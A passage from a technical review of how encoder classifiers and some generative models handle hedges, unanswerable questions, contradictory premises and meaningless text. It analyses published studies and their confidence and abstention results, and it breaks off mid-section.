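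BERT had mostly learned which phrases go with which ratings. In one of the other datasets, clauses after "I was convinced that" usually had ratings between 0 and 1.5. BERT predicted 0.98 for one such clause although the speaker then said "I was mistaken" and the human rating was −2. Among sentences with the same verb, grammatical pattern and polarity, the average variance was 0.19 for BERT's predictions and 0.64 for the human ratings. Graded output can therefore look accurate on average but be wrong when context changes a particular judgement. The model returns a rating without a probability, so these results don't measure its confidence.

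### Words of estimative probability

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested whether language models understand phrases such as "almost certain" and "unlikely". They used a survey in which 123 people gave a percentage for each phrase. The median was 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "probably", 50% for "about even" and 20% for "unlikely".

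Their matching test uses SNLI pairs for which people had rated the probability of the hypothesis. The model must choose between a suitable phrase and one whose median probability is at least 40 points away from the rating. Given a premise about a man taking a picture, it should choose "It is certain that a man takes a picture" over "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". Two reasoning tests combine statements with "and", "or" and similar operators. For example, if one event is likely and another is impossible, it cannot be likely that both happen. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 50.

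| Model | Matching | One-step reasoning | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained only | 53.2 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 54.6 | 49.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on matching | 84.4 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on one-step reasoning | 61.2 | 97.8 | 81.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on two-step reasoning | 62.3 | 85.0 | 91.1 |

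Ordinary NLI training evidently did not teach RoBERTa what these phrases mean. Fine-tuning it on data like that in the tests raised its accuracy to around the human level or a little below. Sileo and Moens also report that the improvement carried over between tests, but this is clearer in one direction than the other. Training on reasoning data raised matching accuracy from 53–55% to 61–62%. Training on matching data left reasoning accuracy at about 63%, the same as the pretrained model's.

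Part of the improvement on the matching test may also come from how often each phrase is correct. "Impossible" is the right option in 25.6% of the validation items. "Improbable" is right in only 1.4%, and if every sufficiently distant phrase is equally likely to be the wrong option, it is wrong about four times as often as it is right. Under the same assumption, a model using only these frequencies could score about 74% without the premise. The fine-tuned model scored higher, at 84.4%, but most of its lead over guessing could come from this shortcut. Testing a model trained without the premises would show whether it does.

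The 40-point rule also excludes the hardest distinctions. "Certain" and "probably" are 30 points apart, so a pair whose human rating is 100% never has "probably" as its wrong option. "Possibly" and "might" are not among the 19 phrases. RoBERTa could therefore do well on this test without distinguishing neighbouring steps on the scale from "definitely" to "might".

### Hedging words in medical exam questions

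A large test can still be uninformative if the classifier can't do the underlying task. Hossain and colleagues used keywords to find hedging words in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and found them in 751 of the 1,273 test items. BERT with temperature scaling had an expected calibration error of only 3.3 points on this subset, which looks like good calibration on hedged text.

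But BERT got only 23.4% of these four-option questions right, which is within the 22% to 28% that random guessing would usually score on 751 questions. A program that gave every option a probability of 0.25 without reading the question would also be right about a quarter of the time, with a calibration error close to zero. BERT's low calibration error shows only that it was not confident while guessing, since its confidence never reached 0.9.

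Their own method, which uses dropout to adjust the network's attention, reduced the error to 0.8 points when they combined it with temperature scaling. Its accuracy was 25.8%, again about chance. The overall figures imply that BERT also got about 25% of the other 522 items right, so there is no difference between hedged and unhedged questions to explain. Even with a more accurate classifier, selecting questions by keyword would be aflawed test, because a hedge somewhere in a long case description may not affect which answer is correct. The tester would need matched versions of each question, with and without the hedge.

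### Representing hedges and producing them

As with ambiguity, a network's internal vectors could hold information about a hedge that its output doesn't show. *Controllable Epistemic Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Srivarshinee, 2026), a two-page AAAI research plan with no experiments, proposes to look for such information in generative models. The plan is to change only the modal in a prompt, trace how the change spreads through the network, and then alter the internal activations to see whether the model treats the statement as more or less certain.

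Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. They tested whether seven models distinguish "may" and "must" used to express belief from the same words used to express permission or obligation. For each meaning, they averaged the modal's vectors across example sentences, then assigned new examples to the closer average. On 160 passages whose meaning 25 adults had checked, pretrained RoBERTa was right for every "may" example and 94% of the "must" examples. Two much smaller versions of RoBERTa scored between 38% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

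Pretrained RoBERTa therefore represents which kind of modal a sentence contains, or at least the context that reveals it. The experiment does not test how strong the modal is, since both "She may be at school" and "She must be at school" count as belief if the speaker is drawing a conclusion. A tester could adapt the method by averaging the vectors for each of "definitely", "probably" and "possibly" and checking whether the averages fall in order of strength. The tester would still need to test the fine-tuned classifier's outputs separately.

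Hedges can appear in both the input and the output of a generative model, but only in the input of an encoder classifier with fixed labels. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) found that expressions of certainty and uncertainty affect the accuracy of generative models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) compared the hedges that 13 models produced with how consistently each model answered when asked repeatedly. It found that different hedges corresponded to similar levels of consistency, and that these levels shifted from task to task.

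## Testing questions that have no answer

A classifier should be confident about an unanswerable question only if it can choose "no answer", so testers have to separate tests that offer that option from tests that don't. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a study of generative models, removes the "I don't know" option from a set of multiple-choice questions because every question has a correct answer when that option is included.

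### How SQuAD 2.0 made its unanswerable questions

Pairing a question with a random paragraph is an easy way to make the question unanswerable, but a classifier can often detect the mismatch from the lack of shared words. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore wanted every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 to be relevant to its paragraph, and every paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the name of the act is a plausible wrong answer.

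Crowdworkers wrote up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph, with answerable questions from the older version of the dataset as examples. The researchers then inspected 100 of the new questions.

| Why the paragraph gives no answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing | The paragraph names the bacterium behind the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
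| Name, number or date swapped | The paragraph gives a forecast from a third report, and the question asks about the fourth | 21% |
| Opposite word used | The paragraph says what helped rainforests spread, and the question asks what made them decline | 20% |
| Incompatible description | A service is free to some subscribers, and the question asks what is free unconditionally | 15% |
| Negation added or removed | The paragraph says what pharmacies outsource, and the question asks what they never have | 9% |
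| Impossible condition | An army leaves a city and returns, and the question asks when it left for good | 4% |
| The question does have an answer | | 7% |

The labeling errors in the bottom row limit what a confidence test can show. If the 7% holds for the whole dataset, even a perfect classifier would disagree with about that share of the "no answer" labels, and some of the overconfidence measured would come from wrong labels.

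When the systems of 2018 wrongly answered an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, they gave the plausible answer planted in the text about half the time, and so did people. The best system scored at least 15 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 than on datasets with automatically generated unanswerable questions. However, *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis that found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy to detect.

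### Comparing the no-answer score with the best answer

BERT answers a question by choosing a span, which is a run of consecutive tokens from the paragraph. The output layer gives every token one score as a possible start and another as a possible end, and adds the two to score a span. Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the classification token. The system returns the best span in the paragraph only if

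s_i + e_j > s_0 + e_0 + τ

Here s_i and e_j are the start and end scores of the best span, s_0 and e_0 are those of the classification token, and τ is a margin the developer tunes.

The margin has a simple meaning in terms of probability. One softmax turns the start scores into probabilities and another does the same for the end scores. A span's probability is the product of its start and end probabilities, so the softmax denominators cancel when we compare two spans:

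ln [P(best span) / P(no answer)] = (s_i + e_j) − (s_0 + e_0)

With a margin of 2, the system answers only if the best span is more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as no answer.

The best margin depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up a third of SQuAD 2.0's training data but half of its development data, so the odds that a question has no answer are twice as high in the development data. If a model's probabilities were exactly right for the training mix, the margin should rise by ln 2, or 0.69, for the development data. In an application where only one question in ten had no answer, it should fall to about −1.5. Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned a similar threshold, on the probability of no answer, and found that it did slightly better than choosing the most probable output. They suggest that the different proportions may be the reason.

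The margin also makes the system's confidence harder to interpret, because the system may return a span when "no answer" is more probable, or the reverse. Reducing the task to two labels, answerable and unanswerable, avoids this problem.

### Confidence about answerability

Hossain and colleagues tested BERT-base on the two-label version, with 5,937 questions. The table shows the model's coverage (the share of questions it answers) and accuracy at three confidence thresholds.

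| Threshold | Coverage before temperature scaling | Accuracy | Coverage after temperature scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47.5% | 70.0% | 0% | – |
| 0.8 | 64.7% | 69.7% | 3.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 77.8% | 68.5% | 18.2% | 67.0% |

Before scaling, BERT's confidence was at least 0.9 on nearly half the questions, but it answered only 70% of those correctly, so it was overconfident on them by at least 20 percentage points. After scaling, its confidence was below 0.9 on every question. A system that answered only when confidence was at least 0.9 would have gone from answering nearly half the questions to answering none.

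Scaling did not change the order of the questions by confidence, so both halves of the table use the same ranking. The 1,078 questions that passed 0.7 after scaling are the ones on which BERT was also most confident before scaling, and it got 67% of them right. We can calculate from the other figures that it got 72% of the next 1,739 right, so its most confident predictions were somewhat less accurate than the next most confident group. Raising the threshold would not have made this system reliable at any temperature.

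Averaging ten dropout passes didn't help much either. Coverage at 0.9 fell to 39%, accuracy stayed at 70%, and the area under the risk-coverage curve improved only from 0.3186 to 0.3150.

Hossain and colleagues define confidence first as the largest probability and elsewhere as the probability that a question is answerable. Only the first definition fits their coverage figures. About half of SQuAD 2.0's development questions are answerable, so if 78% of the questions in a test set with that mix were labelled answerable, at most 64% of those labels could be right, which is below the reported accuracy of 68.5%.

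These figures combine answerable and unanswerable questions, so they don't show which kind caused the confident errors. A classifier that confidently calls unanswerable questions answerable is likely to produce invented answers, while one that makes the opposite error withholds good answers. A tester should report the two error rates separately at each threshold.

The study also compares one answerable question with one unanswerable one by estimating how much each group of layers contributes to the variation between dropout passes. It describes the model as confident on the first and "correctly uncertain" on the second, but the contributions never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. For example, layers 9 to 11 account for 12.6% on the answerable question and 12.5% on the unanswerable one. Such similar results give no reason to think the method can distinguish the two questions.

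### Whether the skill transfers to other questions

A classifier could do well on SQuAD 2.0 by learning how crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions. *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2021) tested BERT-large on simpler questions about where or when an event happened, using sentences from a corpus annotated for events. The sentence contained the answer in 238 cases. In 250 it contained something of the right type (a place or a time) that was not the answer, and in 246 it contained nothing of the right type.

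The question "When was the arrest?" has no competing answer in "He was arrested for his crimes", because the sentence mentions no time. The question "Where is the loss?" does have a competing answer in "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election", because Mexico is a place but not where she lost her seat.

The researchers fine-tuned one model on SQuAD 2.0 alone and two others on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, before SQuAD 2.0. One of those two was trained with MNLI's usual three labels, and the other with only "contradiction" and "not contradiction". The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. On an unanswerable question, a model scores 100 for abstaining and 0 for any answer, so its average F1 on these questions is the percentage on which it abstained.

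| Training | SQuAD 2.0, all questions | New, answerable | New, competing answer | New, no competing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 81.0 | 62.4 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| MNLI with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.9 | 71.7 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
| MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions but on only 28.5% of the easiest new ones. It named a time or place for 176 of the 246 questions whose sentences contained nothing suitable.

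A badly placed margin might explain part of this failure, because scores on single sentences may differ from scores on whole paragraphs. Sulem and colleagues don't report how well the scores ranked answerable questions against unanswerable ones, which would show whether a new margin could have fixed the problem. But the improvement from three-label MNLI training can't come from abstaining more often, since the score on answerable questions also rose, from 62.4 to 71.7.

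The two-label version used the same MNLI examples but helped much less on unanswerable questions. It merged "neutral" with "entailment", so the model never had to learn to recognise when a premise neither entails nor contradicts a hypothesis. This skill is similar to recognising when a paragraph doesn't answer a question, which probably explains the difference. The two-label model also had the highest score on SQuAD 2.0, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked a model that answered 74% of the new questions that had competing answers.

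Sulem and colleagues conclude that the training data needs explicit "no answer" labels. They cite a 2020 study in which methods that abstain when confidence is low (selective prediction) failed to identify unanswerable questions.

### Multiple-choice questions without a right answer

Many multiple-choice classifiers have no "no answer" option. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) tests how a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large responds to questions altered so that none of the choices is right. *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2023) analyses the changes in confidence more closely on two datasets. HellaSWAG has four possible continuations for each description, and Social IQA has three answers to each question about people's behaviour. One Social IQA question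 is why Kendall frightened some dogs away by yelling, and the right answer is "protect their children".

They damaged the items in three ways:

- The No-Question probe deletes the question and its context but keeps the choices.
- The Wrong-Question probe replaces them with the question and context of another item.
- The No-Right-Answer probe keeps the question but replaces the right choice with the right choice from another item.

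An indifferent model gives each of n choices a confidence of 1/n, which is 0.25 on HellaSWAG and 0.33 on Social IQA, and would pick the originally right choice at those same rates. Without the question, RoBERTa still picked that choice on 66% of HellaSWAG items and 46% of Social IQA items. With the wrong question, it did so on 61% and 40%.

When the No-Right-Answer probe replaced the right choice with a wrong one, RoBERTa's confidence moved to the other wrong choices. On HellaSWAG, its average confidence was 0.78 in the right choice and 0.20 in the substitute. On Social IQA, the figures were 0.69 and 0.17.

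Shen and Kejriwal also sorted the changes on each item into four types, based on the average confidence in the choices that had been wrong from the start. They used two significance tests to compare this average with its value before the damage and with the indifferent model's value. The average differs only from its earlier value in a "random-like" shift, only from the indifferent model's value in a "conservative" shift, from both in a "deviated" shift, and from neither in a "hybrid" shift.

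| Dataset and probe | Random-like | Hybrid | Conservative | Deviated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSWAG, No-Question | 1.8% | 48.2% | 47.4% | 2.5% |
| HellaSWAG, Wrong-Question | 2.5% | 54.6% | 39.1% | 3.8% |
| HellaSWAG, No-Right-Answer | 5.7% | 82.2% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Social IQA, No-Question | 7.9% | 78.7% | 10.5% | 3.0% |
| Social IQA, Wrong-Question | 6.0% | 78.6% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Social IQA, No-Right-Answer | 6.4% | 89.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

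An indifferent model should produce mostly random-like shifts, and RoBERTa rarely did. But these categories are weak evidence about confidence, because each test uses only the two or three wrong choices of a single item. Suppose RoBERTa gives the right choice 0.78 and the others 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01. Those three average 0.07, far below the 0.25 of an even split, but in a t-test on three values the difference is not significant at the 90% level the researchers used. Many hybrid shifts may therefore be items on which the test could not detect a real difference.

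Averaging the wrong choices also hides overconfidence. If RoBERTa assigns a probability of 0.25 to the original or substituted choice and 0.73, 0.01 and 0.01 to the other three, those three average 0.25. The item then looks the same as one where every choice gets 0.25, although RoBERTa puts most of the probability on one wrong answer.

The largest confidence on each item is more informative, and we can estimate it from another experiment in the study. Shen and Kejriwal tested whether low confidence could reveal damaged items by mixing equal numbers of intact and damaged ones. They predicted that items whose largest confidence was above the average for the mix were intact and that the rest were damaged. On HellaSWAG with the No-Right-Answer probe, that average was 0.80. Even if every intact item had a confidence of 1, the damaged ones would average 0.60. The table gives this minimum for each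 probe.

| Dataset and probe | Average over intact and damaged items | Minimum average for damaged items | Indifferent model | Accuracy of detecting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSWAG, No-Question | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 58% |
| HellaSWAG, Wrong-Question | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 61% |
| HellaSWAG, No-Right-Answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Social IQA, No-Question | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 70% |
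| Social IQA, Wrong-Question | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Social IQA, No-Right-Answer | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 55% |

The true averages are probably higher, since RoBERTa was not certain about every intact item. Guessing would detect damage 50% of the time, so in most cases confidence was a poor warning sign. Another threshold might have worked somewhat better, because the researchers used the average and did not search for the most accurate value.

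The spread of confidence within items barely changed either. For the No-Right-Answer probe, it fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on HellaSWAG and from 0.33 to 0.30 on Social IQA. The study calls these figures variances, but the variance of four probabilities that sum to 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so they are probably standard deviations.

A model can choose almost at random and still be confident. When given the wrong question, RoBERTa picked the originally correct Social IQA answer 40% of the time, fairly close to the 33% expected from a model with no preference among the answers. Its confidence in its top choice still averaged at least 0.48.

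### Whether an even spread is too strict

Under the indifferent model, all wrong answers are equally bad, but some fit a question better than others. Suppose a tester replaces "protect their children" in the Kendall item with "order a larger pizza". The remaining choice "see the dogs" is a poor explanation for frightening dogs away, but it is at least about dogs. A person who had to choose would probably prefer it, and a classifier that scores it higher has not necessarily made a mistake.

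This objection is strongest for the No-Right-Answer probe, which puts an off-topic choice among wrong ones that the dataset's creators meant to be tempting. Shen and Kejriwal acknowledge that a model can be expected to prefer the related choices. Their earlier study included two datasets with two choices per item, αNLI and PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. After this probe, the method for detecting damage was right only 46% of the time on αNLI and 41% on PIQA, worse than guessing. More damaged items than intact ones must therefore have exceeded the threshold. With two choices, the probe leaves one related and one unrelated answer, which may be easier to choose between than the original pair.

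A fourth probe in Shen and Kejriwal's earlier study supports the same conclusion. It mixed the right answer with four random answers from other items. RoBERTa did better on these five-choice questions than on the originals in three of the four datasets. This is expected of a softmax, which only compares the choices with each other.

In the No-Question probe, the choices alone can give away the intended answer. In HellaSWAG, the right continuation is a real sentence and the wrong ones are machine-generated. RoBERTa picked the right one 66% of the time without a question. If the task were to guess the dataset's label, an average confidence of about 0.66 would therefore be calibrated, and spreading probability evenly across the choices would be underconfident. But someone who submits a blank question to a working system isn't asking for that guess, so any confident answer would mislead them.

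Shen and Kejriwal checked whether simpler clues in the choices, such as their order, their length and the words they share with the question, explained RoBERTa's preferences, and found none that did. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa chose almost at random on damaged items, as the indifferent model would, but also on intact ones. This doesn't show that fine-tuning created the preferences, because an untrained output layer gives arbitrary scores whatever the encoder has learned.

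Expecting a model to spread its confidence evenly across the choices is easiest to defend for the Wrong-Question probe, where none of the choices relates to the question. The researchers checked 25 of these items from each dataset and found none with an accidental right answer. RoBERTa's minimum average confidence on this probe was 0.60 on HellaSWAG and 0.48 on Social IQA. These figures are therefore the best evidence in these studies that RoBERTa is overconfident when no answer is right.

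For the other probes, a tester could show the damaged items to people and ask them to choose the best answer and say whether any answer is acceptable. The share of people who chose each answer would be a fairer target than 1/n for a classifier that has to choose. If most people rejected every answer, the item would also be a fair test for a classifier that can abstain.

### Generative models

A generative model can write a refusal even if the question doesn't offer that option. In a small test with 200 items per dataset, Shen and Kejriwal gave GPT-3.5 Turbo items without a question. It gave no confidence scores for 54% of these items from HellaSWAG, but for only 3% of those from Social IQA.

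*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary details or rest on a false premise, while others concern things nobody knows. A small language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human judgments 88% of the time.

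The best of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on an average of 71% of the questions it should not have answered. GPT-4o abstained on 69%. Model size made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66%, and the 405-billion-parameter version on 68%. Models abstained less often after training for step-by-step reasoning, as the table shows for two models and their reasoning versions.

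| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models hold internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain helped models do so, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

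All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't describe the leading systems of late 2026. The drop after reasoning training may be avoidable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that rewarding efficient reasoning makes models better at abstaining when a question lacks necessary information.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model with a reward for abstaining and states the size of that reward in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.6, the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.6. Changing the reward therefore works much like changing a confidence threshold in an encoder classifier.

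A newer benchmark, *PhantomBench* (2026), contains questions about concepts that do not exist, so any answer that treats them as real is wrong. It reports that a model's behaviour on these questions reliably predicts its behaviour on real but rare concepts. This is useful because testers can invent concepts in large numbers without having to check whether a correct answer exists.

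## Testing contradictory and meaningless text

A text can also fail to settle a question because it contradicts itself. Researchers have placed contradictions within a single text, across a set of premises, and between passages that support different answers. Most of these experiments measure whether a model detects the contradiction, but few record its confidence, and the largest one that does used a generative model. Meaningless text is easier to produce in quantity, and one large test of encoders on meaningless text reports confidence throughout.

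### Text that contradicts itself

There is very little evidence on single texts that contradict themselves. The UAT-LITE study pairs "healthy" with "dying", but this is only one example.

A somewhat larger test comes from MedBayes-Lite, the medical system that combines dropout, calibration and abstention. Hossain and colleagues altered 300 exam questions in several ways, including by adding a symptom that contradicted the rest. They define confidence as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, so an even spread of probability scores 0.

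| Change to the question | Fall in confidence | Rise in abstention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail added | 0.051 | 7.3 points | 37% |
| Contradictory symptom added | 0.033 | 6.0 points | 34% |
| Key evidence removed | 0.015 | 3.7 points | 19% |
| Evidence made vague | 0.000 | 0 points | 16% |

Irrelevant details don't change the right answer, yet they lowered the system's confidence more than contradictory symptoms did. Hossain and colleagues consider the extra caution appropriate in both cases, but the system may have become less confident only because the questions were longer or less familiar. To separate the effect of contradiction from that of length or unfamiliarity, a tester would need to add a consistent symptom of similar length to the same questions.

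The same study sorts its test questions by keyword into 13 clinical categories, including "contradictory evidence". Its example keywords for that category are "however", "despite", "inconsistent" and "conflicting". These words don't reliably identify contradictions. "The fever persisted despite antibiotics" is consistent, and "The patient has never smoked and smokes ten cigarettes a day" is a contradiction that contains none of these words. The category may therefore contain few contradictions or none.

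Its results appear only as bars in a chart, without numbers. The chart shows "harmful" overconfident errors, defined as those in categories with a severity weight of at least 2.5. Contradictory evidence has a weight of 2.0, so an error on a contradictory question counts only if the question also belongs to a more severe category, such as diagnosis. The chart therefore can't show how the system's confidence responds to contradiction.

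### Inconsistent sets of premises

*Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth label, "paradox", to the usual three NLI labels. For example, if the premises are that Bob is not good, that anyone who is not good is round, and that Bob is not round, then "Bob is round" is a paradox because the premises support both it and its negation.

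In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so "Anna is tall" would be a paradox too. LogicNLI avoids this by allowing only reasoning from causes to effects. It labels a statement a paradox only if such reasoning leads to both the statement and its negation.

The researchers fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on 16,000 generated items, each with 24 facts and rules. A quarter of the 2,000 test items were paradoxes. BERT got 55.9% of the test items right, XLNet 65.4% and RoBERTa 68.3%. A group of students got 77.5% right, and guessing would get 25%.

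All three models did better on a version without paradoxes, where RoBERTa reached 80.7%. But the items in that version were also shorter, with only 15 facts and rules, and length may explain much of the difference. When Tian and colleagues cut the four-label items to 16 facts and rules by removing irrelevant sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was 83.4%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that paradoxes are especially hard, and the study gives no separate accuracy for them.

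In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) reduced the task to two labels, consistent and contradictory. One contradictory set of sentences reads: "Every artist is a beekeeper. Every beekeeper is a carpenter. No carpenter is a dentist. Some artist is a dentist." The researchers generated sets of 15 to 30 such sentences, labeled them with an automated theorem prover, and removed any sentence that contradicted itself. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA on 60,000 sets for each of five types of grammar.

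Average accuracy ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the grammar, and guessing would give about 50%. Most of the contradictions, though, could be proved from only three or four of the sentences. For four of the five grammars, the models recognised 98% or 99% of the contradictory sets with short proofs, but only 70% to 84% of those with long proofs.

The skill also transferred poorly. RoBERTa learned to detect contradictions in sets built around chains of "every" and "no" sentences, with 96% accuracy even when the test chains were longer than those in training. Its accuracy was only 54% on randomly generated sets with the same grammar. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models learn patterns created by how the data was generated, not the underlying logic.

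Neither study reports confidence, and both used models trained to recognise inconsistency, so they don't show what an ordinary NLI classifier does with inconsistent premises. LogicNLI would make this easy to test. A tester could train an encoder on the version without paradoxes, then give it paradox items. High confidence in either entailment or contradiction on those items would be a mistake.

Few encoder tests from 2025 or 2026 use inconsistent premises. One of the closest, *Let's CONFER* (2025), tests RoBERTa and DeBERTa on conditional sentences and presuppositions, which is a different problem. An earlier study, *Neural models for Factual Inconsistency Classification with Explanations* (2023), trains BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to classify how a claim conflicts with its context. Those models are meant to label the conflict, so high confidence can be correct.

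### Passages that support different answers

A question-answering system that searches a large collection often finds passages that disagree. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested how such disagreement affects a model's confidence. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, is a generative model rather than an encoder classifier. It is based on T5-large, which processes the passages with an encoder and generates the answer word by word with a decoder.

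The model received 100 Wikipedia passages for each question. About 17 of them contained the answer in the NQ-Open dataset, and about 22 in TriviaQA. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. They then replaced the answer in some passages with a random name, number or date of the same type. For example, they might change the year the Buffalo Bills won their division from 1995 to 1936.

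When Chen and colleagues put a substitute answer in half of the relevant passages, the model still gave the original answer to 52% of the NQ-Open questions and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They take this as evidence that the model falls back on what it learned in training when the passages disagree. The model also relied on just a few passages. When only the three passages it weighted most kept the original answer and the rest had the substitute, it gave the original answer 69% of the time on NQ-Open.

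The researchers measured confidence with the generation probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the words in the answer, and with a calibrator, a separate model trained to predict whether the answer is right. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each score fell after the change.

| Relevant passages changed | NQ-Open, generation probability | NQ-Open, calibrator | TriviaQA, generation probability | TriviaQA, calibrator |
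|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.2 | 57.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| 50% | 49.7 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 79.9 |
| 75% | 49.9 | 56.8 | 73.8 | 80.6 |
| 100% | 52.2 | 57.0 | 74.2 | 77.6 |

On NQ-Open, the generation probability was about as likely to rise as to fall. The TriviaQA results look better, but the unexpected answer, rather than the disagreement between passages, may have lowered confidence. When all the relevant passages contained the substitute (bottom row), they no longer disagreed with each other, yet confidence fell about as often as when only half contained it.

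This comparison assumes that confidence means confidence in whichever answer the model gives. The paper describes it as confidence in the correct answer, but that doesn't fit the bottom row. With every passage changed, the model almost never gave the original answer, so that answer's probability should have fallen for nearly every question. The table also doesn't show how far confidence fell, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 counts the same as one from 0.99 to 0.50.

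In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues edited the sentences so that they no longer supported the answer. For example, they changed "won" in "The 1995 Bills won" to "did not win", "might win" or "will win", or used a language model to replace the verb. Even when they edited every sentence containing the answer, the model being tested still gave that answer 71% of the time after negation and 84% to 87% of the time after the other edits.

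The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the calibrator's confidence score fell in this experiment. The main text gives 30% to 40% of questions, while a table in the appendix gives 63% to 70%. The lower figures may be the share of questions for which the score didn't fall. A chart in the appendix shows the scores shifting slightly downwards overall, which supports the higher figures but suggests that most of the falls were small.

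Finally, the researchers trained new calibrators to abstain when passages conflict. Each test pair presented the same question once with its original passages and once with conflicting ones. The ordinary calibrator scored 12.6% when half of the relevant passages contained a random substitute. The score apparently counts a pair only if both decisions are right, because always answering would otherwise score 50%. Training on conflicts of this kind raised the score to 98.6%, but the same calibrator scored only 13.6% when the conflicting passages came from two valid readings of an ambiguous question. Learning to detect artificial substitutions didn't help it with more natural disagreements.

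Later work often studies a different conflict, between a passage and what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, treats this as a common type of "knowledge conflict". *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests five generative models on such conflicts. Each model first answers each two-way or multiple-choice question five times without a passage, so that the researchers can choose questions on which the passage contradicts something the model has demonstrably learned. A similar check would be useful for encoders.

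### Nine ways to make text meaningless

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, studied how encoders respond to meaningless text. They altered ordinary examples using nine transformations intended to leave no correct label. Their main model was RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned separately on five datasets for NLI, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis. For tasks with two texts, they altered only one, which in NLI was the hypothesis.

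Four transformations rearrange words. Sort puts them in alphabetical order, Reverse reverses their order, and Shuffle mixes them so that no two words that were neighbours in the original stay together. CopySort replaces the hypothesis with the premise's words in alphabetical order.

Another four keep only the tokens that matter most to the model's prediction. The researchers estimated the importance of each token i as

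importance_i = t_i · ∇L_i

where t_i is the token's vector and ∇L_i shows how the training loss would change if that vector changed slightly. Drop deletes the less important half of the tokens. Repeat replaces them with copies of one of the most important tokens, and Replace swaps them for random tokens. CopyOne replaces the whole hypothesis with the most important token from the premise.

The ninth transformation, PBSMT, uses phrase-based statistical machine translation, an older type of machine translation. The researchers trained one system per label to turn premises into hypotheses. The generated hypotheses are usually ungrammatical but contain phrases that often occur with that label.

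To check that the altered sentences were meaningless, Gupta and colleagues showed crowdworkers 100 sentences from each transformation, mixed with 900 unaltered ones. Three people judged each sentence, and the majority marked 8% of the unaltered sentences as incomprehensible. The table gives the majority judgments for the altered sentences, along with RoBERTa's results on MNLI.

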